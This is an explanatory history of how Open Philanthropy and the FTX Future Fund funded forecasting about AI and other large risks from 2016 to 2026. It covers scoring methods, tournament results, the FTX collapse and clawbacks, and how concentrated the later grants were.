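# How Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund paid for AI-focused forecasting

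## The first grants, 2016–2021: from academic research to questions about AI

Judgmental forecasting means using judgment to estimate the probabilities of future events when data alone cannot settle the matter. Between 2016 and 2026, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund paid for much of the organised judgmental forecasting about artificial intelligence and other large risks. Both funders grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

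Open Philanthropy advises donors on where to give. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion in giving since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The FTX Future Fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It did not open until February 2022, so the grants in this section are all Open Philanthropy's, and it ended nine months later when FTX went bankrupt.

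Open Philanthropy spends part of its money on reducing risks from "transformative AI", which Luke Muehlhauser, the staff member behind most of its early forecasting grants, defines as software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. A funder with this goal has trouble knowing which policies would help. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser points out that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, or might raise it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He therefore wanted to fund research on how AI may develop, as well as better advice to governments.

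In *AI Timelines*, written in 2021 when he was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He acknowledged that these topics had no "field" of experts devoted to them, but he did not want to leave the forecasting to AI researchers, because building advanced systems and forecasting them are different activities. He thought the work was closer to modelling an election or trading in financial markets than to an academic discipline.

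### How people make forecasts and score them

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, members of the public give probabilities in answer to questions with fixed deadlines, and the site combines them. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes how this works on a platform that Open Philanthropy funded. Each participant enters a probability from 0 to 100% with a short rationale, and can change it as news comes in. The crowd forecast starts as the plain average of these probabilities, though INFER planned to give more weight later to people with good records. When the outcome is clear, the operators "resolve" the question by ruling on the answer.

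A prediction market produces a forecast through trading rather than averaging. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a price of 70 cents serves as a forecast of 70%. Someone who thinks the true chance is 85% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. A customer can also hire a team of forecasters with proven records instead of relying on a crowd. Good Judgment Inc. sells forecasts made this way. Hypermind, a forecasting company, recruits forecasters and pays them prizes based on their accuracy.

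INFER scores its forecasters with the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters also use. In its simplest form it is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast that comes true scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A 70% forecast that does not come true scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Some sites add up the errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles all of these figures.)

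One question shows very little about a forecaster, but over many questions forecasters score best by giving the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time. Someone who says 70% will have an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who exaggerates to 90% will average a worse 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

Many questions about AI ask for a quantity, such as the best result on some test by a given date. Forecasters spread their probability over a range of values, and Metaculus grades each forecast with a logarithmic score. A forecast spread evenly over the whole range earns zero, and one that puts more than that even share on the true value earns a positive score.

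### Philip Tetlock's research

The earliest of these grants funded academic research unrelated to AI. Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had run forecasting tournaments for political experts since the mid-1980s and found that the experts often did little better than chance. His Good Judgment Project then entered a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and beat every other entrant. During the tournament, the project ran randomised trials on its forecasters and found that an hour of training and working in teams each improved accuracy. The best 2%, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, kept their lead from year to year, which luck would not explain.

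In December 2015 Tetlock proposed the Alpha Pundit Challenge on Twitter, a project to turn prominent commentators' vague predictions into explicit numbers. Open Philanthropy got in touch, and in 2016 it gave him $500,000 to spend as he liked on his forecasting work. He also had in mind "adversarial collaboration tournaments", in which experts on both sides of a polarised issue, such as US health-care reform, would set questions for each other to answer. The hope was that people would argue more carefully if they had to state numbers in public.

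Open Philanthropy acknowledged weaknesses in the grant. Tetlock had little time to spare, and he already had $200,000 from another funder, so the new money might only replace money from someone else. Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that the pundit project would convert at least five more predictions by the end of 2016. This early forecast was cautious, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

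AI did come up that spring, when Open Philanthropy's staff asked Tetlock how to improve their own forecasting. *A conversation with Philip Tetlock* (2016), Open Philanthropy's notes on the discussion, records his suggestion that they break distant outcomes into clusters of nearer ones. A funder wondering whether AI would soon disrupt labour markets could list the signs it would expect to see first, such as driverless Ubers by the end of 2017, and forecast those. For disputes about when strong AI would arrive, he recommended that each camp pick indicators it expected to predict better than its opponents would. Much of what Open Philanthropy later paid for used short-range, checkable questions in place of a long-range one, as he had suggested.

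In 2017, Open Philanthropy made a larger grant to the University of Pennsylvania. The grant totaled $1,550,000, including $250,000 added in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017). Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman were to design a system for group reasoning that rewarded good contributions to a policy debate or a forecast. They also hoped to find "super analysts", people unusually good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The grant paid for development and early testing, but not for a study that could confirm whether the system worked. Like the 2016 grant, it funded research and did not provide forecasts that Open Philanthropy could use.

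### Buying forecasts about AI

That changed when Open Philanthropy signed a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for work on forecasting the future of machine learning. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* gives the date as July 2019. Carl Shulman, an outside investigator, recommended the contract, which Open Philanthropy filed under risks from advanced AI.

The main product was Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, a public tournament that opened in December 2020. It offered $50,000 in prizes over three rounds of roughly 30 questions each, covering the short, medium and long term, plus an essay contest. The largest share, $20,000, was for the people who did best across all three rounds.

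In between, Open Philanthropy used the same kind of contract for the pandemic. It paid Good Judgment Inc. $75,500 to produce and publish COVID-19 forecasts, updated daily. Most of the forecasters had ranked in the top 1–2% in the earlier government-funded tournaments. The first forecasts were public by 17 March 2020, when Muehlhauser (2020) announced them in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* as an aid to health planners and the public. Hypermind also had a COVID-19 contract, for $72,000.

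Open Philanthropy awarded two more AI contracts in March 2021, both to Hypermind. The first, for $121,124, paid the company to work with Metaculus on the AI tournament, whose questions covered hardware, benchmark performance, research trends and economic impact. Hypermind put the same questions to its own forecasters, and Metaculus barred its contestants from answering them on both platforms. The second, for $147,180, had the less specific purpose of supporting "forecasts on AI development".

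Open Philanthropy also paid for a Hypermind contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up in August 2021. His name appears in neither contract description, but the looser wording of the $147,180 contract fits the contest better. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In August 2021, Open Philanthropy separately gave Berkeley $53,983 to help Steinhardt develop a course, an award that Good Ventures lists under forecasting.

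It is unclear how much weight Open Philanthropy gave to any of this. When Karnofsky set out the evidence behind his AI timelines in 2021, he relied on a survey of AI researchers and a set of technical reports, many of them by Open Philanthropy. He did not list crowd forecasts from Metaculus or Hypermind as part of that evidence.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed for Open Philanthropy the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd only narrowly beat chance. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on Metaculus, and about three in ten forecasts did worse than spreading probability evenly across the possible answers. Prize money had not produced better forecasts than usual, although the questions may have been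 harder than usual.

Prieto also checked whether the crowd tended to overestimate or underestimate progress, by looking at where the true value fell in each forecast. There was no overall bias across the questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI systems improved on benchmarks faster than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected.

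The benchmark result deserves more weight than the results for computing and paper counts. One of the computing measures was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI, and paper counts over six months can rise and fall with conference deadlines. Prieto cautioned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted the analysis, and that most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

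An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, had better results. Its forecasters, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on questions about quantities and did not lean in either direction. The experts may not explain the better results, because the average covers only eleven questions, which were different from the later ones.

Steinhardt's contest produced the most striking miss, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system scored 6.9% in August 2021. Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. Video recognition also improved more than they forecast, though by a smaller margin, while resistance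 to deliberately misleading images improved somewhat less. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop of AI researchers that progress on MATH had been much faster than the commissioned forecasts predicted.

The forecasters had some excuses. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%, so a day's delay would have made their forecast look too high. Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid a second team, chosen for its record and its interest in AI, whose software had no such limit. Even that team's forecast for 2026 put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile. In 2023 Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but again fell far short on MMLU, where the Metaculus crowd did better. Although the 2022 forecasters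 were far too low, they had expected faster progress on MATH than Steinhardt found plausible when he first saw their numbers.

### Platforms for policymakers

The contracts with Metaculus and Hypermind for AI forecasts totalled about $368,000. In September 2021 Open Philanthropy committed nearly 22 times as much to a Defense Department-backed centre at the University of Maryland, the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). The grant came to $7,993,780 and covered two years. ARLIS was to use the money to develop two forecasting platforms for policymakers, in a project led by its chief scientist, Adam Russell.

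Open Philanthropy had taken smaller steps in this direction. In 2020 it gave the political scientist Michael Horowitz $29,432 to study how the US government could use numerical forecasts in its decisions. It had also funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that started a crowd-forecasting site called Foretell in early 2020. CSET describes Foretell's method as connecting forecasts of near-term events to the large questions that policymakers care about, such as technological competition between the United States and China. Tetlock had recommended a similar approach in 2016.

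The ARLIS project built on Foretell. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told the site's more than 2,000 forecasters that it was now part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). ARLIS would run INFER with Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, on a grant from Open Philanthropy. Russell did not give the amount, but the laboratory, project leader and funder all match the September award, made four months earlier. Government policymakers would define the questions, at first on subjects such as American competitiveness in AI, advanced computing and biotechnology.

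It is less clear whether both platforms came into full use. INFER's August 2022 participant guide describes separate sites for people inside and outside the government. When the program moved to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) mentioned the public site but described classified government sites only as a future goal. Activity on the public site was growing, and INFER reported 30% more forecasts in its 2023 season than in the one before. That count doesn't show whether the forecasts changed any official's decisions.

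INFER did not require forecasters to have a background in its subjects. Russell told the University of Maryland that for forecasting ability "expertise is not a good predictor of being right". Tetlock had given Open Philanthropy a more mixed account in 2016, when he said that specialists in Good Judgment's workshops had typically forecast better than outside generalists in the specialists' own field. None of the AI tournaments of 2019–2021 compared the two groups on the same questions, so they did not settle whether specialists forecast better.

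With the ARLIS grant, Open Philanthropy had moved from paying for answers to funding platforms where people could keep asking questions. It later gave Metaculus, which it had once hired for $100,000, $5.5 million to improve its platform. It also kept funding academic research. In October 2021 it gave the University of Pennsylvania $275,000 to plan forecasting tournaments. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* credits that work to Tetlock, who was by then the institute's chief scientist. A large tournament on existential risk followed in June 2022, but Schukraft states in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy provided no funding specifically for it.

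## The FTX Future Fund in 2022: its forecasting grants and what the collapse did to them

The FTX Future Fund joined Open Philanthropy as a second large funder in late February 2022. It gave away money from FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, who had worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, ran it with a few colleagues, including Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. They wanted to spend quickly and treated their first year as a test of new ways to choose grants.

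### How the fund chose its grants

The Future Fund (2022) reported in its first public update that it had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, by mid-June. More than half of the money, about $73 million, went to 25 projects its staff had found themselves. The rest went out through two experiments: a network of regrantors and an open call for applications.

A regrantor was an outside person with a budget from the fund, usually between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The fund set aside over $100 million for more than 100 regrantors. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the staff checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and typically approved it within 72 hours. By June the regrantors had made 168 awards worth about $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any.

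The open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69. The fund usually answered applicants within about two weeks. The staff were disappointed with the call, which took about twice as much of their time as they had hoped and attracted few founders from outside effective altruism. They preferred regranting, because most of the regrants went to projects they would not otherwise have known about.

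That verdict rested on early impressions, because most of the projects had barely started. The staff estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have made without deferring to the regrantor. They planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, and FTX collapsed within weeks of the trial's end.

Forecasting came under the heading "Epistemic Institutions", which had 21 awards worth about $8 million, or 6% of the total. Twelve of these awards came from regrantors and nine from the open call, the fund's two experiments, and none came from the staff's own grantmaking. The $8 million is only a rough guide to spending on forecasting, because the heading also covered other work and some forecasting work could equally count as AI research.

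### What it wanted from forecasting, and what it announced

The fund published a list of projects it hoped to support. It wanted political decision-makers to use forecasts, and it was particularly interested in methods for forecasting ten or more years ahead. It hoped for new prediction markets that could win regulators' approval, attract many users and include questions about the future course of AI. The list also included an institute where excellent forecasters could make a full-time career.

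The fund's most specific proposal was to take 100 of the most important charts from Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems and progress, and ask superforecasters to extend each one by 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years.

The main forecasting awards that followed were these:

| Recipient | Announced sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting | $2 million | Launch a team of paid expert forecasters |
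| Manifold Markets (investment) | $1 million | Build a play-money prediction market |
| Sage | $700,000 | Build a forecasting platform and pay forecasters |
| Manifold Markets (grant) | $500,000 | Run prediction markets for charity |
| Good Judgment Inc. | $300,000 | Forecast Our World in Data charts |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Repeat a 2016 survey of AI researchers |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $200,000 | Develop Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain estimates |
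| Nathan Young | $182,000 | Build a website for writing forecasting questions |
| J. Peter Scoblic | $25,000 | Write and answer questions about nuclear war |

These grants total about $5.2 million. Metaculus also received a grant but did not give the amount when it announced the project. Only the AI Impacts survey was specifically about AI. Most of the money was for platforms, tools and teams that could forecast many subjects.

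Three groups took up the Our World in Data idea. Good Judgment and the Swift Centre planned to forecast the site's charts, and the Swift Centre planned to emphasize the reasons behind its numbers. In October 2022, Metaculus opened a public tournament on 30 of the site's measures, including carbon dioxide emissions, supercomputer performance and nuclear stockpiles. A group of Metaculus's professional forecasters answered the same questions as the public.

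The main difficulty of long-range forecasting is that nobody can wait 100 years to find out who was right. Metaculus therefore divided its tournament's $20,000 in prizes by time horizon. It would reward accuracy on the 1-year and 3-year questions, and well-reasoned written analysis on the 10-, 30- and 100-year questions. The analysis prizes could encourage careful thinking about the distant future, but they could not test whether the long-range forecasts were accurate.

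### Manifold's investment and its grant

Manifold ran a website where anyone could create a market and bet on it with play money. It was a few months old when the fund supported it in two ways. Linchuan Zhang, a regrantor who had reviewed an earlier Manifold application for another fund, offered to lead Manifold's first investment round in March 2022. He proposed $250,000 immediately at a valuation cap of $10 million, and another $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount from other investors.

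The investment used a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. The cap limits the price the early investor pays. Suppose Manifold's next investors valued it at $20 million, and ignore the effect of issuing new shares. Without a cap, $250,000 would buy 1.25% of the company. With the $10 million cap, it would buy 2.5%, worth $500,000 at the new price. If the new valuation were $5 million, the cap would make no difference and the money would buy 5%. If Manifold failed before the investor received shares, the investor would probably get little or nothing.

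The matching condition gave Manifold's founders a reason to persuade others to back the company. Meeting it in full would bring in $1.75 million, including $1 million from the Future Fund. The fund listed the full $1 million in June without mentioning the condition, so Manifold may not have received all of it by then.

The $500,000 grant gave the fund no shares in Manifold Markets and was for a project to let people bet real money on condition that all the proceeds went to charity. Manifold explained in its application that US regulators had shut down earlier attempts at real-money prediction markets, and it hoped the charity condition would avoid this problem. It asked for $1–2 million and said the least it could work with was $500,000. The fund took eight weeks to decide and awarded the minimum.

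Most of the proposed budget was for matching users' donations, to attract more people to the markets. Manifold hoped for 1,000 participants in the first round and 10,000 within a year, by which time it wanted users to be donating $1 million.

Readers of the application had doubts. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster who disclosed his own dealings with the Future Fund, expected the markets to attract mostly people who already gave to charity, in which case the bets would largely move donations from one donor's favourite cause to another's. He also warned that traders would have to watch the markets constantly, since anyone who missed a piece of news could lose to someone who saw it first. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, accepted that the second concern was serious and hoped that an easy-to-use site would eventually address the first by attracting donors from outside effective altruism.

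Because the grant was for charitable work, Manifold set up a separate non-profit, Manifold for Charity, to receive it. Manifund's *What happened to impact markets* dates the award to around April 2022 and describes the charity as a side project at the time. The charity later became Manifund, a funding platform.

### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022 the fund offered prizes to anyone who could change its views on AI. It was already spending tens of millions of dollars on the subject, based on a few difficult judgements that its staff thought others had not examined closely enough. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead gave his probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world to a similar degree. An entrant could win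 $500,000 by moving one of his probabilities to a stated threshold.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Thresholds for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses much of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The top prize was $1.5 million, for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions, or the standard critique of Beckstead's position, even if he did not change his mind. It promised at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, so it would pay out at least $195,000 even if nobody won a larger prize.

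Unlike the Metaculus tournaments, this contest could not be settled by events, because nobody would know for decades whether most of the claims were true. The fund would instead reward arguments for being persuasive, and it would be judging criticism of its own views. To reassure sceptical entrants, it asked Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters to independently review some of the most popular or nominated entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone one of the largest prizes, that person could receive at least $200,000.

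The panel was a sensible check on bias, but superforecasters had no proven skill at this task. Beckstead acknowledged that they had a better record only on shorter-term events, and compared them to a lay jury of smart, impartial people.

One critic objected that the prize would draw talented people away from AI safety work, because a person could predict everything about AGI correctly and do nothing to improve the outcome. He thought researchers generally did best when they followed their own judgement about what was most useful, and that a very large prize for one kind of work would distort their choices. He also doubted that better predictions of AGI's arrival date would help much in choosing between safety methods, because that choice depends mainly on which methods are technically plausible.

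The reply was that the answers could be unusually valuable to this funder. If the fund became convinced that AGI would very probably lead to disaster, it might devote almost all of its money to preventing that disaster. The critic largely agreed that specific considerations like this could outweigh his general argument. But the reply depended on the fund having hundreds of millions of dollars left to direct, and seven weeks after the announcement it had no money to give.

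### The collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's staff announced their resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI 2023). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that had funded the grants. They expected many of the fund's commitments to go unpaid. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

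The collapse affected recipients differently depending on whether their money had already arrived. ABI noted that some university researchers never got the grants they had expected, while others tried to return theirs without waiting to be ordered to. Beckstead wrote that people working on the AI Worldview Prize now seemed very unlikely to be paid, and encouraged them to save their entries for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning.

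For its AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy accepted essays first published from 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize, to 31 May 2023, so entrants could reuse work they had written for the cancelled competition. Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six entries, with a top prize of $50,000. The judges looked for considerations that changed their beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and entrants did not have to move a probability past a fixed threshold.

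### How the clawbacks worked

Recipients who had been paid also risked having to return the money. A bankruptcy estate collects what remains of a failed company to repay the people it owes, who in FTX's case included its customers. US law allows the estate to demand the return of some payments the company made before it failed. Gifts are especially exposed to these clawbacks because the company received nothing of equal value in exchange. A charity could owe money even if it had known nothing about the fraud and had already spent the grant.

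It also mattered which organisation had made the payment. The news site Puck, in a passage quoted on Manifold Markets, described the Future Fund as a collection of entities, including a charitable foundation, charitable accounts belonging to its board members and other, undisclosed entities for investing in companies. A recipient might not know whether its money had come directly from a bankrupt FTX company or through an intermediary.

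Organisations that received FTX money through an intermediary could still be asked to return it. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through the New Venture Fund and passed it on to its top charities. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds in May 2024, and the settlement protected the charities from claims.

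The largest repayment among these cases came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism organisations. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They kept smaller sums from earlier years. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks, also returned its FTX money and published the outcome of its settlement to help other recipients who might face claims.

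The forecasting awards were all much smaller than the Effective Ventures payments, and small claims were expensive to pursue. A commenter on Robinson's announcement said the estate's lawyers charged up to $2,000 an hour. At that rate, Nathan Young's $182,000 grant would pay for 91 hours of work. The commenter also pointed out that the estate had to file only its larger proposed settlements on the court's public docket. A forecasting group could therefore have repaid some money without creating an obvious public record.

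The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing, until November 2024, to bring claims in a US court, and it does not appear to have obtained an extension. A letter demanding repayment did not count as bringing a claim. By the end of that month, a recipient was probably safe in the United States if the estate had not filed a complaint against it and the recipient had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Other countries' laws may allow longer; New Zealand's, for example, may allow six years.

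### What happened to the forecasting groups

The announced sums don't reliably show what forecasting groups received. The Swift Centre had the largest announced award, at $2 million, but said in 2026 that it had not received millions. It is unclear how much of the award arrived before the collapse, or whether the centre had to return any of it. The same uncertainty applies to Sage, Good Judgment, AI Impacts, Young and the makers of Squiggle. At least three groups, Sage, the Swift Centre and Metaculus, later received grants from another large funder, Open Philanthropy.

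Metaculus was a month into its Our World in Data tournament when FTX failed. A reader asked whether the prizes still had funding, and whether Metaculus would pay them even if FTX's estate took the grant back. Metaculus promised that the winners would receive their money. This promise moved the risk from the forecasters to Metaculus. It is unclear how much of the grant Metaculus had already received or whether it kept the money.

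Manifold's Future Fund money can be traced furthest. In early 2023, Manifold was helping the blog Astral Codex Ten run a $20,000 funding round for forecasting projects, and readers wanted to know whether any of the money came from FTX. None of the prize money did. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* explained that Manifold had spent some of its Future Fund money on its charity program and on developing its platform, and that the rest was in an account "pending final disposition". It is unclear how much was left or whether it eventually went to the estate.

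The Future Fund had received a right to future shares in Manifold in return for its $1 million investment, so the estate could try to sell that right instead of demanding the cash back. In February 2023 the bankruptcy court allowed the estate to sell minor assets, including shares and future equity interests, without treating each one as a major transaction. The Block's *Court approves sale of certain FTX investments, tokens and equity shares* (2023) counted around 185 FTX investments of $1 million or less. The Manifold stake would fit that description if a bankrupt FTX company owned it. But the Future Fund sometimes invested through other vehicles, and it is not clear who owned this stake or whether anyone sold it.

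Manifold's charity, which the Future Fund had paid to start, continued after the fund collapsed. Its first new venture, Manifund, tested "impact certificates" in the Astral Codex Ten round. Investors paid for forecasting projects upfront, and a final funder would later buy shares in the projects that turned out well. If the funder valued a project highly enough, its early investors could profit. This was supposed to give people with good judgement a reason to find promising projects before a larger funder did.

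Manifund also adopted regranting in 2023 and credited the Future Fund with pioneering it. Manifund let donors give budgets to regrantors of their choice and made the process public, whereas the Future Fund had not published a list of its regrantors. Manifund has run a regranting program for AI safety every year since, and its *Regranting in 2026* asked donors to fund another round.

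## Open Philanthropy as the main funder, 2022–2026

FTX's collapse left Open Philanthropy as the main funder of forecasting about AI and other large risks. In May 2022, six months before FTX went bankrupt, Open Philanthropy had already given Metaculus $5.5 million to improve its forecasting platform, 55 times what it had paid for the AI tournament in 2019. It gave another $3 million in 2023, according to its list of grants to Metaculus. Open Philanthropy hoped that a better platform would give organisations working on AI, biosecurity and pandemics more accurate forecasts to act on.

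In December 2022, Open Philanthropy took on a second large recipient, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock had co-founded. It committed $6,305,675 over three years, or about $2.1 million a year, a figure it last updated in June 2023. FRI was to compare forecasting techniques and build a new platform to improve public policy and reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

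FRI also received smaller sums for single projects. It got $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI, much as Tetlock had suggested in 2016, and $60,000 for a study of accuracy in large forecasting competitions. Open Philanthropy also gave FRI a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled forecasting grants alongside its main work and had little time for them. One person who asked Muehlhauser about funding in January 2023 recalled hearing that Open Philanthropy would make no new forecasting grants until it had hired someone to run them. Metaculus still got its $3 million that year, so the pause probably affected newcomers more than groups Open Philanthropy already supported.

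### A dedicated program

Open Philanthropy hired Benjamin Tereick, an economist, who joined in August 2023. He had worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute on how to reward and combine forecasts about the distant future. Javier Prieto, who had analysed the results of the Metaculus AI tournament, moved from Muehlhauser's team to work with Tereick full-time. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* on 19 February that forecasting was now one of Open Philanthropy's official focus areas.

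The program's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. Tereick wanted to fund projects that persuaded decision-makers to use forecasting, and projects that produced accurate forecasts on questions that could change their decisions. He planned to keep supporting research and the wider community of forecasters because he thought useful forecasts depended on both. He was not yet sure which kind of project was most promising and expected to try several.

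Tereick and Prieto also ran forecasting inside Open Philanthropy. Its grantmakers had long given probabilities for the main outcomes they expected from a grant, as they did for Tetlock's pundit project in 2016, and later checked whether those outcomes had happened. The two men managed this system and arranged forecasts for colleagues who needed them. Most of this work stayed private.

Readers of *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024), the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what the program was for. Tereick confirmed in his replies that Open Philanthropy had made past grants partly to inform its own decisions, and he expected this motive to remain important. He also accepted that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than people might have hoped a decade earlier, and that it was fair to ask why businesses weren't paying for forecasts if they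 were so valuable. He said his team would ask applicants such questions far more often than grantmakers in other areas did.

He was less interested in other ways of thinking about the future, such as scenario planning, where people describe possible futures without giving them probabilities. He thought these methods had a weaker theoretical basis than forecasting and no better evidence behind them, but he would consider projects that combined them with forecasting.

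One reader complained that the money had gone overwhelmingly to community sites "like Manifold and Metaculus". Tereick thought this was partly right, but pointed out that Open Philanthropy had never funded Manifold and that FRI, one of the largest recipients, was not a platform. Besides running a public website, Metaculus sold the services of professional forecasters and ran tournaments that other organisations paid for.

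The program was small by Open Philanthropy's standards. Tereick estimated that forecasting had received about 1% of its spending so far, and he did not expect a dramatic change. Later totals fit his estimate. By early 2026, forecasting had received about $45 million out of more than $4 billion in total spending, or about 1.1%.

### What the program funded

The new program began by continuing to support organisations that Open Philanthropy already knew. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records a third platform grant, of $2,750,000, in April 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave about $3 million for RAND's forecasting platform, which succeeded the INFER platform that ARLIS had built with its $8 million.

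The largest award came in February 2025. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, FRI received two grants totalling $10,080,000 over three years, which raised its support from about $2.1 million to about $3.4 million a year. Some of the money was for addressing a basic problem with forecasts of existential risk: nobody can score them in the usual way. If a forecaster gives humanity a 5% chance of extinction within a century, its survival would not show whether that figure was accurate, and nobody would be left to score the forecast after an extinction. FRI was also to estimate such risks and look for early warning signs that people could observe and score much sooner.

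Open Philanthropy also funded Sage and the Swift Centre, two former Future Fund recipients. Their totals are hard to establish. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch, a successful forecaster, wrote that each had received millions of dollars, but he later accepted that he was wrong about the Swift Centre.

The program also began to pay for forecasting by AI. It gave $610,000 to Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, and $356,000 to FutureSearch, a company that uses language models for research and forecasting. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* dates the FutureSearch grant to May 2025. The company was to work on generating forecasting questions automatically and to make the results free to the public.

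A good forecasting question takes time to write. The writer has to set a deadline, choose a source that will settle the answer, and anticipate unusual cases that could lead forecasters to disagree about what happened. Developers of AI forecasters need thousands of such questions to train and test their systems. Old questions work poorly for testing because the answers may be in a model's training data, so the model can appear to forecast an event when it is only recalling it.

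### How concentrated the money was

Public lists in early 2026 put Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants since 2016 at roughly $45 million. Most of that went to three organisations.

| Recipient | Approximate total | Share of $45 million |
|---|---|---|
| FRI | $16.7 million | 37% |
| Metaculus | $11.9 million | 26% |
| ARLIS | $8.0 million | 18% |
| RAND | $3 million | 7% |
| Everyone else | $5.4 million | 12% |

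The ARLIS grant dates from 2021. Grants from 2022 onward total about $34 million, and roughly four-fifths of that went to FRI and Metaculus. Tetlock's projects and FRI, which he co-founded, together received about 42% of the full total. That share includes about $2.3 million for his projects at the University of Pennsylvania before FRI existed.

Metaculus, ARLIS and RAND together received about half of the money in the table. That is a large share, but the complaint that funding went "overwhelmingly" to platforms still seems overstated.

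These shares are approximate because the lists appear to be missing some grants from 2025. A commenter on Abramovitch's essay counted $15.9 million from the forecasting program that year. The FRI and FutureSearch grants account for $10.4 million, which leaves about $5.5 million for other recipients, more than the lists seem to include. If $5 million is missing and all of it went to other organisations, the combined share of FRI, Metaculus and ARLIS would still be about 73%, down from 81%.

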